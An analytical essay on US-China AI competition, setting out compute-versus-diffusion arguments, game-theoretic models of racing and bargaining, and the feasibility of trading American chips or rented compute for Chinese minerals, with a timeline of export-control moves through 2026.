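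China's factories give it the advantage in industry. *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that cheap open models help Chinese companies put AI into factories, logistics networks and robots. Military use is harder to compare because both countries keep much of it secret. In a long war, the country that could replace lost drones and missiles faster would have a large advantage even if its models were slightly worse.

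### The case that compute decides

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that compute matters more than any other input. Most past improvements in AI came from using more of it. Anthropic expects the advantage of having more compute to compound as AI takes over more of the research, because extra chips would help find better algorithms, which would make the chips even more useful.

On this view, China is clearly behind. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. Anthropic thinks tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months in the best models. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from the policies it recommends.

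National totals may be the wrong measure of compute, however. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to keep up. He thought China could already match the 100,000-chip clusters that American companies were using, and perhaps build clusters several times larger, but he expected this approach to fail once a single model needed millions of chips. By August 2026, Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much compute as Huawei's data centre at Horinger, so the gap was already wide at individual sites too.

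Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes that being first would settle the contest, because AI has no clear finish line and the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. It says the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its chip controls. Most tests show a somewhat larger gap, but still one far smaller than the difference in compute would suggest. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories stayed close through distillation and loopholes in the controls. If Anthropic is right, the gap should widen once the loopholes are closed, which would be a fairly clear test.

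### The case that diffusion decides

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries rise by spreading new technologies through their economies, not by inventing them first. His theory covers general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have many uses and keep improving but require other changes before they bring much benefit. Factories gained little from replacing one large steam engine with one large electric motor, but gained much more later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor.

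In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across American industry. That spread depended on a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan was strong in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, and Ding points out that American businesses adopted computers more widely and American universities trained more people to program them.

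If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead in models matters less than how many companies can use them well. This doesn't necessarily favour China. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply to Anthropic in his ChinAI newsletter, Ding argues that China has a "diffusion deficit". For example, Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at about half the American rate.

Ding's history covers only a few changes of economic leadership, and each had other causes, such as population, natural resources and war. AI may also spread faster than electricity did, because a company can start using a new model without laying cables or buying machines. Microsoft, whose survey CSIS cites, calls AI the fastest-spreading general-purpose technology in history. But fast adoption doesn't yet disprove Ding's argument, because such surveys measure how many people use AI, not how much it raises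 output.

### How fast will AI improve itself?

Anthropic and Ding disagree mainly about how fast AI will advance and be put to use. Suppose two countries follow the same path six months apart. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the other country. If AI speeds up its own development and capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and thinks an army could use a new capability within weeks, so it considers even a short lead very valuable.

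Ding thinks AI may take ten years or more to have a large effect on national power. He found that electricity changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. He accepts that AI could be different if it improves itself, but doubts that organisations could adjust quickly. In one OpenAI experiment, three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code, and they had to reorganise their work around supervising AI agents. Ding expects such reorganisation to be much harder across a whole economy or army. A reader replied that he still dismissed the possibility of very fast improvement too quickly.

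Even if AI spread slowly through the economy, AI research wouldn't necessarily slow down. The few companies that develop the best models could reorganise around AI long before hospitals or car makers did. Ding could therefore be right about the economy as a whole while Anthropic was right about the race to build the best models.

American laboratories hope that AI will write the code and do the research for its successors. Many Chinese researchers expect AI to improve itself differently, according to Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, describes a model that also controls a body, acts in the physical world and learns from the results. This would be slower, but factories and robots would help, so China might not be so far behind in the race to a transformative system. Qian suspects that each country's view of AI partly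 reflects what it already has. Chinese developers who are short of chips, for example, have good reason to prefer a theory in which chips matter less.

### How each side describes its position

American officials mostly say that the United States is ahead. "We are leading China, and all others," President Trump says in a statement quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Some American analysts find this complacent. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the West can keep its advantage only if allied countries pool their demand and production to match China's scale.

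American companies usually add a warning, as OpenAI did in 2025 with its "electron gap". In May 2026, Anthropic described the United States as in a very strong position that it could soon lose. A company that wants government help has reason to describe its country's position this way, because officials would see no need to act if the lead were secure, and action might seem pointless if it were already lost.

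Chinese descriptions vary more. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories worry about falling further behind because they lack compute, and that an executive at a large cloud company described the effect of access to American chips as "huge, really huge". But Anthropic chose these remarks to support its case for export controls. The executives also have a reason to say they are short of chips, because they want Beijing to let them buy foreign ones.

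Chinese officials and state media more often suggest that the controls don't work. Anthropic thinks this may be an attempt to persuade Washington to drop the controls. If so, the Chinese government gains by making its position look stronger, unlike Chinese companies, which gain by looking weaker.

Others in China reject the American idea of the race. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, says China is focused on using AI to solve practical problems, while the United States is pursuing AGI. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, considers spreading AI to everyone more important than AGI. The scholar Di argues in *China's AI Strategy* that China should compete for users in third countries with open-source technology and low prices. However, Beijing's March 2026 five-year plan also calls for exploring ways to develop AGI.

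The weaker side may also hide its position. Harithas expects China to conceal both strengths and weaknesses, for example by building large data centres at aluminium smelters, where their electricity use would attract little attention. He thinks the United States might not discover major Chinese advances until one or two years after they happen.

### Why knowing a rival's strength can be dangerous

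*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to study how information affects a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

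A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. These are equal when

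s = Δ/e

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the safest it can be without tempting the laggard to overtake it. At that level, the leader has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the gap were 0.6, the leader could be completely safe.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, because they rarely win and so seldom face the consequences of cutting corners. If the teams don't know even their own capability, they all choose the same level of safety. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the model's formulas.

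| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

When capability usually matters more than cutting corners (μ = 3), knowing the rival's capability doubles the risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner will have taken risks only if both teams are weak. Teams that know both capabilities take risks whenever their capabilities are close, which happens more often than both being weak. But when capability matters less and enmity is moderate, knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer.

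Ding cites this model to dispute Anthropic's claim that a close race would discourage safety. But the passage he quotes is about the number of teams, not the gap in capability between them. When teams know each other's capability, the model supports Anthropic's claim, because a larger gap lets the leader be safer.

### What changes when luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model, a country with a lead of k in performance, which is capability minus safety, wins with probability

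1 / (1 + exp(−m × k))

Decisiveness, m, is how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.1 gives the leading country a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 10, and 99 percent if m is 50. When m is low, cutting corners hardly improves a country's chances, so both countries stay careful.

Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's strength. In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that open information was safer than secrecy when decisiveness (m) was below about 6, and more dangerous when it was higher. At 6, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 percent chance of winning. As in the earlier model, countries that don't know even their own capability are always at least as safe as countries that know only their own.

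The race becomes more dangerous if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each country then bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival. This kind of race probably fits AI better than one in which only the winner can cause a disaster, because both countries keep releasing new systems as they compete.

Secrecy has had different effects in past races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had only 4 missiles to their 40. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, because its rivals didn't know how far behind they were. Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to illustrate their model,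 not to test it.

For AI, decisiveness depends on how predictable progress is. If more compute reliably produces better models, as Anthropic believes, a small lead matters a great deal, and publishing accurate comparisons of two close rivals could make them take more risks. If progress depends on unpredictable discoveries, publishing them should make the race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues also treat a larger prize for winning as higher enmity, because it makes losing worse. If Ding is right that being first brings little lasting power, countries have less reason to cut corners on safety, however decisive a small lead is.

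### Why disagreement makes a deal harder

The race models leave out negotiation. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why countries fight when war harms both sides and a deal could avoid that harm. In his example, two countries have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives the winner the full $100. A country that thinks it has an even chance of winning expects to get $30 from a war ($50 minus the $20 cost), so it accepts any deal worth more than that.

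The table shows what happens when both countries are equally pessimistic or optimistic. Fearon gives the cases of 50 and 100 percent, and the others come from the same calculation.

| Each country's estimate of its own chance of winning | Least it will accept | What the first country could get in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $10 | $10 to $90 |
| 50% | $30 | $30 to $70 |
| 70% | $50 | Only $50 |
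| 100% | $80 | No deal possible |

In negotiations over AI, the alternative to a deal is usually continued competition rather than war, but the same reasoning applies. A government that expects to win the competition will demand more in exchange for limiting it. The more expensive or dangerous both governments think the competition is, the more overconfident they can be and still reach a deal.

Fearon explains that countries often disagree about their chances in a war, even though they could in principle share what they know, because each gains by exaggerating its strength or hiding its plans. Neither then believes what the other says. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance. Japan knew much more about both armies, but revealing what it knew could have given up a military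 advantage.

Sharing secrets might not settle a disagreement about AI, because two analysts with the same figures for chips, power plants and robots could still disagree about which matters most. Fearon accepts that analysts can reach different conclusions about a complicated world, though he doesn't count this as a fully rational explanation for war. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and warn that a country might enter a crisis without knowing its rival had already hacked its systems.

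### When does uncertain rank calm a race?

Uncertainty is most likely to calm a race when neither country knows which inputs will matter. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this situation, since organisations know what resources they have but not which approach will succeed. But in their model, teams that know nothing think they have equal chances. A country that is sure its strongest input will decide the race isn't uncertain in this sense, even if outside experts are.

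The effect therefore depends on what each government believes. The table combines the race models with Fearon's argument.

| What the two governments believe | Pressure to cut corners | Chance of a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Both think they are far ahead | Low | Poor |
| Both think they are slightly ahead | High | Poor |
| Both think they are slightly behind | High | Better |
| One thinks the race is close, and the other thinks it is far behind | High for the first | Depends on what the first learns |

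Both governments could think they are far ahead if Washington looked at chips and Beijing at factories. Neither would see a need to hurry, but a deal would be hard to reach because each would wait for the other to make concessions. If both thought their lead was small, they would have the same trouble making a deal and would also race.

If Washington worried mostly about electricity and Beijing about chips, both could think they were slightly behind. Each should then accept less in a deal. But each would also have reason to speed up, and companies can start new projects faster than governments can negotiate. In the models, being far behind removes the temptation to race if everyone knows about the gap. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, finds that a weak laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. When capabilities are secret, however, weak countries may take the most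 risk.

In the last case, one country races against a rival that isn't really competing, as the United States did with missiles in the late 1950s. Better information would help by showing that the gap was large. Without it, the rivals can misread each other's precautions. AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

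The situation in 2026 doesn't fit any row exactly. Even China's official index puts the United States first, so the two sides disagree less about who leads in AI than about how much the lead matters. This should make the race less intense as long as Beijing cares more about using AI than about being first to AGI. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

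That could change quickly if AI began to improve itself much faster. Chinese leaders would then feel less reassured by their factories, and American leaders would have more reason to fear a rival only a few months behind. Washington might also misjudge what China was already doing. Qian notes that the Chinese company MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code, although other Chinese companies saw MiniMax as a purely commercial business with no interest in AGI.

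## When do different strengths make a trade possible?

A trade is possible when each government controls something the other lacks and values more than its owner does. The best examples are American AI chips and Chinese minerals. But they are awkward to exchange because delivered chips keep working for years, while China can stop shipping minerals at any time.

### Which inputs can change hands?

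The table shows how each country could get the inputs in which the other leads.

| Input | Leader | How the other country could get it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | United States | Licensed sales |
| Compute | United States | Rental from data centres abroad |
| Frontier models | United States | Paid access online |
| Minerals and magnets | China | Shipping |
| Batteries, transformers, robots | China | Shipping |
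| Engineers | China | Migration |
| Electricity | China | None, because power can't cross the Pacific |

China can still sell transformers and batteries that help American companies deliver and store their own power. It could in theory also offer to run American models in Chinese data centres, but that would put the models within reach of the Chinese government, and the US government would be unlikely to allow it.

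Governments can't deliver engineers either. Washington can offer visas and Beijing can let people leave, but each engineer decides whether to move. China's lead in open-weight models gives it little bargaining power, because Beijing can withhold only future versions.

A government also needs control over what it offers. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between the country where a company is headquartered and the country where production takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while production in Vietnam accounts for four. Hosting a company's headquarters or its production is not enough to give a government control.

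Washington can restrict sales of Nvidia's Taiwanese-made processors because its export rules cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. But it can't guarantee the supply of those processors. American AI itself depends on Taiwan's suppliers, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* points out, so a promise of chips would be unreliable during a crisis there.

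A trade also requires a willing buyer, because a government gets nothing for offering a product that its rival won't let companies buy. In 2025 Chinese regulators banned purchases of two chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, apparently to help domestic chipmakers, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). Washington has since banned imports of new Chinese humanoid robots.

The value of a chip concession depends on the chip. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that export controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, so lifting them would let the same budget buy 60 percent more compute. IFP calculated that a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip weakened by 30 to 50 percent would have 12 to 17 times the computing power of the H20. Each of these chips would equal about 1.8 to 2.5 H100s, so fewer than 500,000 would match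 the combined computing power of all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026.

Smuggling reduces what Washington can demand in return for an export licence. Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China in 2024 and 2025, while China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If that figure includes the power used by whole data centres, it equals about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* treats closing smuggling routes as necessary whether Washington wants to sell compute to China or withhold it.

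### How exposed is each economy?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. Its study traces chips through input-output tables to model a shock in Taiwan and a decoupling, in which countries stop trading with each other.

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. Suppose electronics companies buy 20 cents of chips for each dollar of their output, and carmakers buy 10 cents of electronics for each dollar of cars. Each dollar of cars then depends on 2 cents of chips, even if carmakers buy no chips directly. Economists trace such links through a whole economy by putting the purchases per dollar of output into a matrix, A, and calculating (I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. The result gives the total output, direct and indirect, that each industry must supply for a dollar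 of final sales.

Older tables grouped chips with computers and other electronics. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses newer data in which chips are a separate category.

China's large manufacturing industry probably explains much of its exposure. Manufacturing's share of the economy is more than two and a half times as large in China as in the United States, a ratio close to Epoch AI's. The estimate therefore mostly concerns the ordinary chips in cars, phones and appliances, and doesn't measure how much either country's AI laboratories would suffer.

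According to a wider estimate in Insurance Journal (2026), a war over Taiwan would also hurt China more than the United States, reducing China's GDP by 11 percent and America's by 6.6 percent in the first year. South Korea would lose 23 percent and Japan 14.7 percent, so two of America's closest allies would lose a larger share of GDP than either rival.

The country that would lose more economically can still have the stronger bargaining position. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* argues that dependence on Taiwan's chips could give China the advantage, because American support for Taiwanese resistance could bring long economic turbulence that would be politically unsustainable. China could lose more output and still hold out longer, especially if Beijing chose when the crisis began and had stockpiled chips.

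Input-output tables can also miss cheap materials that factories can't do without, because they measure dependence in money. Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (2026) reports that China supplies just over 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use, but has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chip production requires. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) finds that a specialty gas and chemical industry worth roughly $5 billion supports a chip industry worth $1 trillion. Chip production stops without these supplies, even though they cost only about half a percent of what the chip industry earns.

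### How long would each side need to replace the other?

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argue that unequal dependence is a source of power, because the country that would lose less from ending a relationship can ask for more within it. They distinguish sensitivity, the harm a country suffers before it has time to adjust, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after it has tried the alternatives.

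China has low sensitivity but high vulnerability to a cutoff of American chips. If the United States stopped all sales tomorrow, the Nvidia chips already in China would keep running. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and it expects the gap in rated performance per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027.

American dependence on Chinese minerals is nearly the reverse. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in radio and power chips, and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, which is used in batteries, according to The Straits Times. A shortage can hurt quickly. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May 2025 because it lacked rare-earth magnets, less than two months after Beijing restricted exports. Other countries can make these products, though, given enough time and money.

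The times below are rough and come mostly from individual projects.

| Dependence | Replacement | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| China on Nvidia's chips | Huawei's chips | Beyond 2030 |
| US on gallium | Extraction at alumina refineries | Probably a few years |
| US on rare-earth magnets | New mines, refineries and factories | About 3 years for a factory, a decade or more for an industry |
| US on Chinese transformers | Factories in the US and allied countries | About 3 years for a new factory |

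Gallium is probably the easiest mineral to replace because producers can extract it at existing refineries that process aluminium ore. In October 2025 the US government agreed to invest in an Australian plant that is planned to produce 100 tonnes a year. American companies use only about 20 tonnes a year, although their foreign suppliers need it too.

Magnets are harder to source outside China. The American company MP Materials announced a large magnet factory in July 2025, with Pentagon support, and expected to start commissioning it in 2028. Japan began looking for other rare earth suppliers after China cut off exports to it in 2010, and took about a decade to reduce China's share of its rare earth imports from around 90 percent to around 60 percent.

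Transformers come from many countries, including South Korea and Mexico, but factories outside China have little spare capacity to make up for the loss of Chinese ones. Waits for critical grid components have doubled in three years, and a new transmission line in a rich country can take four to eight years, according to International Energy Agency estimates that Yew and Wen cite. Hitachi Energy plans to open a large transformer factory in Virginia in 2028.

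China could also threaten to withhold products that have little to do with AI. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), from the congressional commission on economic and security relations with China, estimates that as much as a quarter of the active ingredients in American medicines may come from China, directly or through India. It also lists older chips and printed circuit boards, which connect the parts of nearly every electronic device. But USCC expects that keeping Chinese circuit boards from American users would be difficult in practice, because many probably arrive inside products assembled in other countries.

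### How can linking two issues help both sides?

Issue linkage means settling two disputes in one bargain, so that countries can trade a concession on one for a concession on the other. Tollison and Willett (1979) studied linkage in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, when most well-known cases looked like attempts by a country dominant in one area to get its way in others. They used the economics of exchange to give another reason for linkage, which is that it can let countries complete more agreements that benefit both.

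Suppose licensing chip sales leaves Washington 2 points worse off and Beijing 5 points better off, while supplying minerals leaves Beijing 2 points worse off and Washington 5 points better off. The seller's loss is the lead or bargaining power it gives up, minus its profit from the sale.

| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Only chips | −2 | +5 |
| Only minerals | +5 | −2 |
| Both | +3 | +3 |

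Neither government would make its concession alone, but each gains 3 if they make both.

Now suppose American officials decide that the chips would help China's army, and so count selling them as a loss of 6 points instead of 2. The trade as a whole would then leave Washington 1 point worse off. Beijing would still gain 3, so it could add something else, such as an aircraft order that means a loss of 1 point for Beijing and a gain of 2 for Washington. With the order included, Washington would gain 1 point overall and Beijing 2.

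In *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983), the negotiation scholar James Sebenius showed that adding an issue can create room for an agreement or destroy it. If Beijing insisted on a concession over Taiwan that left Washington 10 worse off and Beijing 5 better off, the total gain would fall from 3 to −2, and no way of dividing it could satisfy both sides.

Linking negotiations also raises transaction costs, a point that *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) credits both pioneering papers with emphasising. In the paper's own model of negotiations among many countries, linkage can increase cooperation on one issue while reducing it on the other. Between two countries, a simpler danger is that a dispute over smuggled chips could interrupt magnet shipments to carmakers that don't buy AI chips.

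Linkage also gives governments a reason to create new restrictions. If Beijing blocks minerals and then offers to release them, Washington gains 5 points compared with the blockade but nothing compared with the earlier trade. Patel and colleagues report a similar case, in which US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington had to resume Nvidia sales to restart Chinese mineral shipments. This looks more like the coercive linkage that Tollison and Willett began with than the mutual kind they recommended.

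### When do relative gains block a deal?

A government may reject a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits its rival more. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states fear this because today's partner could be tomorrow's enemy. A simple way to write the worry is

value of a deal = own gain − w × rival's gain

The weight w is how much a government minds each point its rival gains. The government refuses a trade if w is at least its own gain divided by its rival's gain.

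| Washington's gain | Beijing's gain | Washington refuses when w reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

When w is 1, a government cares only about the difference between the two gains, so an even deal is worth nothing to it. In the deal that gives Washington 2 and Beijing 4, Beijing wouldn't refuse until its own w reached 2. Even a moderate concern about relative gains can therefore lead the side that gains less to refuse an uneven deal.

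Grieco's own formula takes a state's own gain and subtracts k × (rival's gain − own gain), where a larger k means the state worries more about its rival. It gives the same decisions as the simpler formula with w = k/(1 + k), which is always below 1. A state that follows Grieco's formula therefore never rejects a deal that benefits both sides equally, however large k is.

Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the worry that a partner will gain more hinders cooperation most when only two countries matter. With many countries, one that gains less than its partner can still move ahead of the rest, and one that refuses a deal may fall behind those that accept it. AI is close to the two-country case, since no third country is near the United States and China.

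The wider chip market has more competitors. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), which argues for fewer controls, estimates that American firms could lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year if the United States and China stopped trading semiconductors entirely. Companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would pick up about four-fifths of that, and companies in mainland China only $9 billion. The United States would therefore lose market share mainly to its allies if it refused to sell. But the estimate measures sales, and Washington worries less about who earns the money than about what China could do if it couldn't replace the chips with equally good ones.

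Robert Powell argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that a rival's larger gain is dangerous if the rival can turn it into military power and use that power without losing much itself. If fighting would be too damaging, cooperation becomes easier. By this reasoning, concern about a rival's gains should differ from one good to another. Washington has much more reason to worry about chips that could improve Chinese weapons or cyberattacks than about a larger Chinese profit on electrical transformers.

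### Why is it hard to swap chips for minerals?

Chips and minerals also deliver their value at different speeds. Suppose each concession in the original example lasts five years, and each year the recipient gains 1 point and the giver loses 0.4. If Washington delivers all the chips at once, Beijing could stop supplying minerals after a year.

| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal for five years | +3 | +3 |
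| Chips delivered at once, minerals stop after a year | −1 | +4.6 |
| Compute rented each year, both stop after a year | +0.6 | +0.6 |

If the chips are all delivered at once, Beijing does better by stopping its side of the trade early. Washington could then refuse new export licences, but it couldn't take back the chips. Renting compute by the year removes this advantage because either side can end the arrangement, which would also make renting less attractive to Beijing.

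Even when the two sides trade every year, each is tempted to take its rival's delivery and send nothing back. Doing so earns 1 point that year instead of 0.6 but ends the trade. If a government values each year's gain at δ times the previous year's, where δ is between 0 and 1, trading indefinitely is worth 0.6/(1 − δ). That is at least as much as the 1 point from sending nothing when δ is at least 0.4.

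A government that doubts the trade will last gives less weight to future deliveries, which means a lower δ. If Washington expected American magnet factories to open next year, or Beijing expected Huawei to catch up, it would have less to lose by cheating. A fixed end date also makes cheating more tempting, because in the final year neither side has future deliveries to lose.

James Fearon, who studied how overconfidence prevents deals, also argued that a country growing stronger can't reliably promise not to use that strength to demand more later. Better information doesn't solve this problem. Chips could create it if they help China build better AI, which then helps it design better chips.

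Rhodium Group estimated in December 2026 how much of its compute lead the United States might give up. It compared compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms in 2030, under two scenarios. In the first, Chinese companies can rent compute from large American cloud companies. In the second, Washington enforces controls on rental and smuggling and withdraws its licences for H200 chips.

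| China's own chip production | US lead with rental | US lead with strict controls |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| Grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

A concession on compute reduces Washington's lead much more if Chinese chip production falls short, because rented compute then makes up for chips that China couldn't have made. If production grows quickly, export controls preserve less of the lead. Officials who disagree about Huawei's prospects will therefore disagree about what Washington should demand in return for access. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others argue that chip sales would keep China dependent and so give Washington power over it later, but this works only if Beijing lets the dependence last.

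### What happens when a country uses a chokepoint?

A chokepoint is a good or service that few suppliers control and that buyers can't quickly replace. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how global networks create chokepoints. Trade and finance often pass through a few central hubs because sharing them is cheaper. A government with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use that authority, can watch what passes through or cut off an opponent. In 2012, for example, SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions.

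Magnets and batteries give China a similar position. Rhodium Group warns that restricting them could disrupt production of robots, humanoids and self-driving vehicles in the United States and allied countries.

Restricting a key input also gives the other side a reason to replace it. Kyle Chan told Congress that China was trying to bring nearly every major part of chip production home in response to American controls. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) reports a finding that the controls helped Chinese companies remove weak points. China's restrictions have given the United States a similar incentive. AEI recommends building mineral reserves and having chipmakers test second suppliers in advance. It considers full American self-sufficiency in chips unrealistic but thinks these cheaper steps could greatly reduce China's leverage.

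American controls can't be the only cause of China's efforts to make its own chips, because its "Made in China 2025" plan set targets for domestic chips in 2015, seven years before the broad controls of 2022. Those efforts may also take years to succeed. If Huawei remains years behind Nvidia until 2030 while new gallium and magnet plants open outside China, China's leverage will shrink faster than America's. Beijing would then have reason to trade while its minerals are still hard to replace, and Washington would have reason to wait.

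A full embargo pushes buyers to replace a supplier faster than a threat held in reserve does, but the threat still gives them some incentive. Zhao Minghao, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, told The Straits Times that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" because it has paused some mineral restrictions without abolishing them. American companies that know the restrictions could return still have reason to look for other suppliers.

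### What would make a trade hold?

The theories and figures suggest seven conditions, which an exchange of chips or compute for minerals meets only in part.

| Condition | Chips or compute for minerals |
|---|---|
| Each government controls what it offers | Mostly, although American chips depend on Taiwan |
| Each side values what it gets more than what it gives | Plausible for weaker chips, disputed for the best ones |
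| Neither side expects to replace the other soon | True for China's need for chips, less so for American needs |
| Neither side gains so much more that its rival refuses | Harder when the chips have military uses |
| Deliveries come in small steps that either side can stop | Possible with rented compute, not with large chip sales |
| Each side can check what the other delivers | Easier for minerals than for smuggled chips |
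| Each government can bind its own agencies | Doubtful in Washington |

The last condition matters because a negotiator may not control every agency that can break the deal. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told The Straits Times Beijing recognises that American agencies have "different practices". Chinese negotiators might reasonably ask for more in return for a presidential promise if a government department could undo it with a new rule.

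Of the exchanges considered here, trading rented compute for minerals comes closest to meeting the conditions, because each side could stop deliveries about as quickly as the other. Washington could limit the compute available to any one customer, and American cloud companies could report unusual use. Beijing could ship minerals monthly under general licences, so factories would notice any slowdown early. The two sides would still need to agree on what counts as a breach, since a late shipment might result from a customs problem and a blocked customer might be a suspected front for the Chinese army.

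## What have Washington and Beijing traded since 2024?

Since 2024 Washington and Beijing have mostly agreed to pause their own restrictions rather than exchange chips for minerals. They came closest to a direct swap in July 2025, when Washington let Nvidia resume sales of a weakened chip soon after China began releasing more rare-earth magnets. In November 2026 Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips, but China kept exporting minerals.

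| Date | What happened | Kind of exchange |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | US widens chip controls; China bans three minerals | Retaliation |
| April 2025 | China restricts rare earths; US blocks the H20 chip | Separate escalations |
| July 2025 | US allows H20 sales again as magnet exports recover | Closest to a swap |
| October–November 2025 | Truce in South Korea | Both sides suspend threats |
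| December 2025–January 2026 | US allows H200 sales | US concession with no stated Chinese one |
| September 2026 | Truce extended to 10 January 2027 | Both suspensions continue |
| November 2026 | US restricts rented compute; China extends its mineral pause | New US restriction, no retaliation yet |

### From the mineral ban to the South Korean truce

On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration widened its chip controls. It restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and added 140 organisations in China and other Asian countries to the Entity List, a US export blacklist, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a move The Straits Times describes as retaliation for the chip controls.

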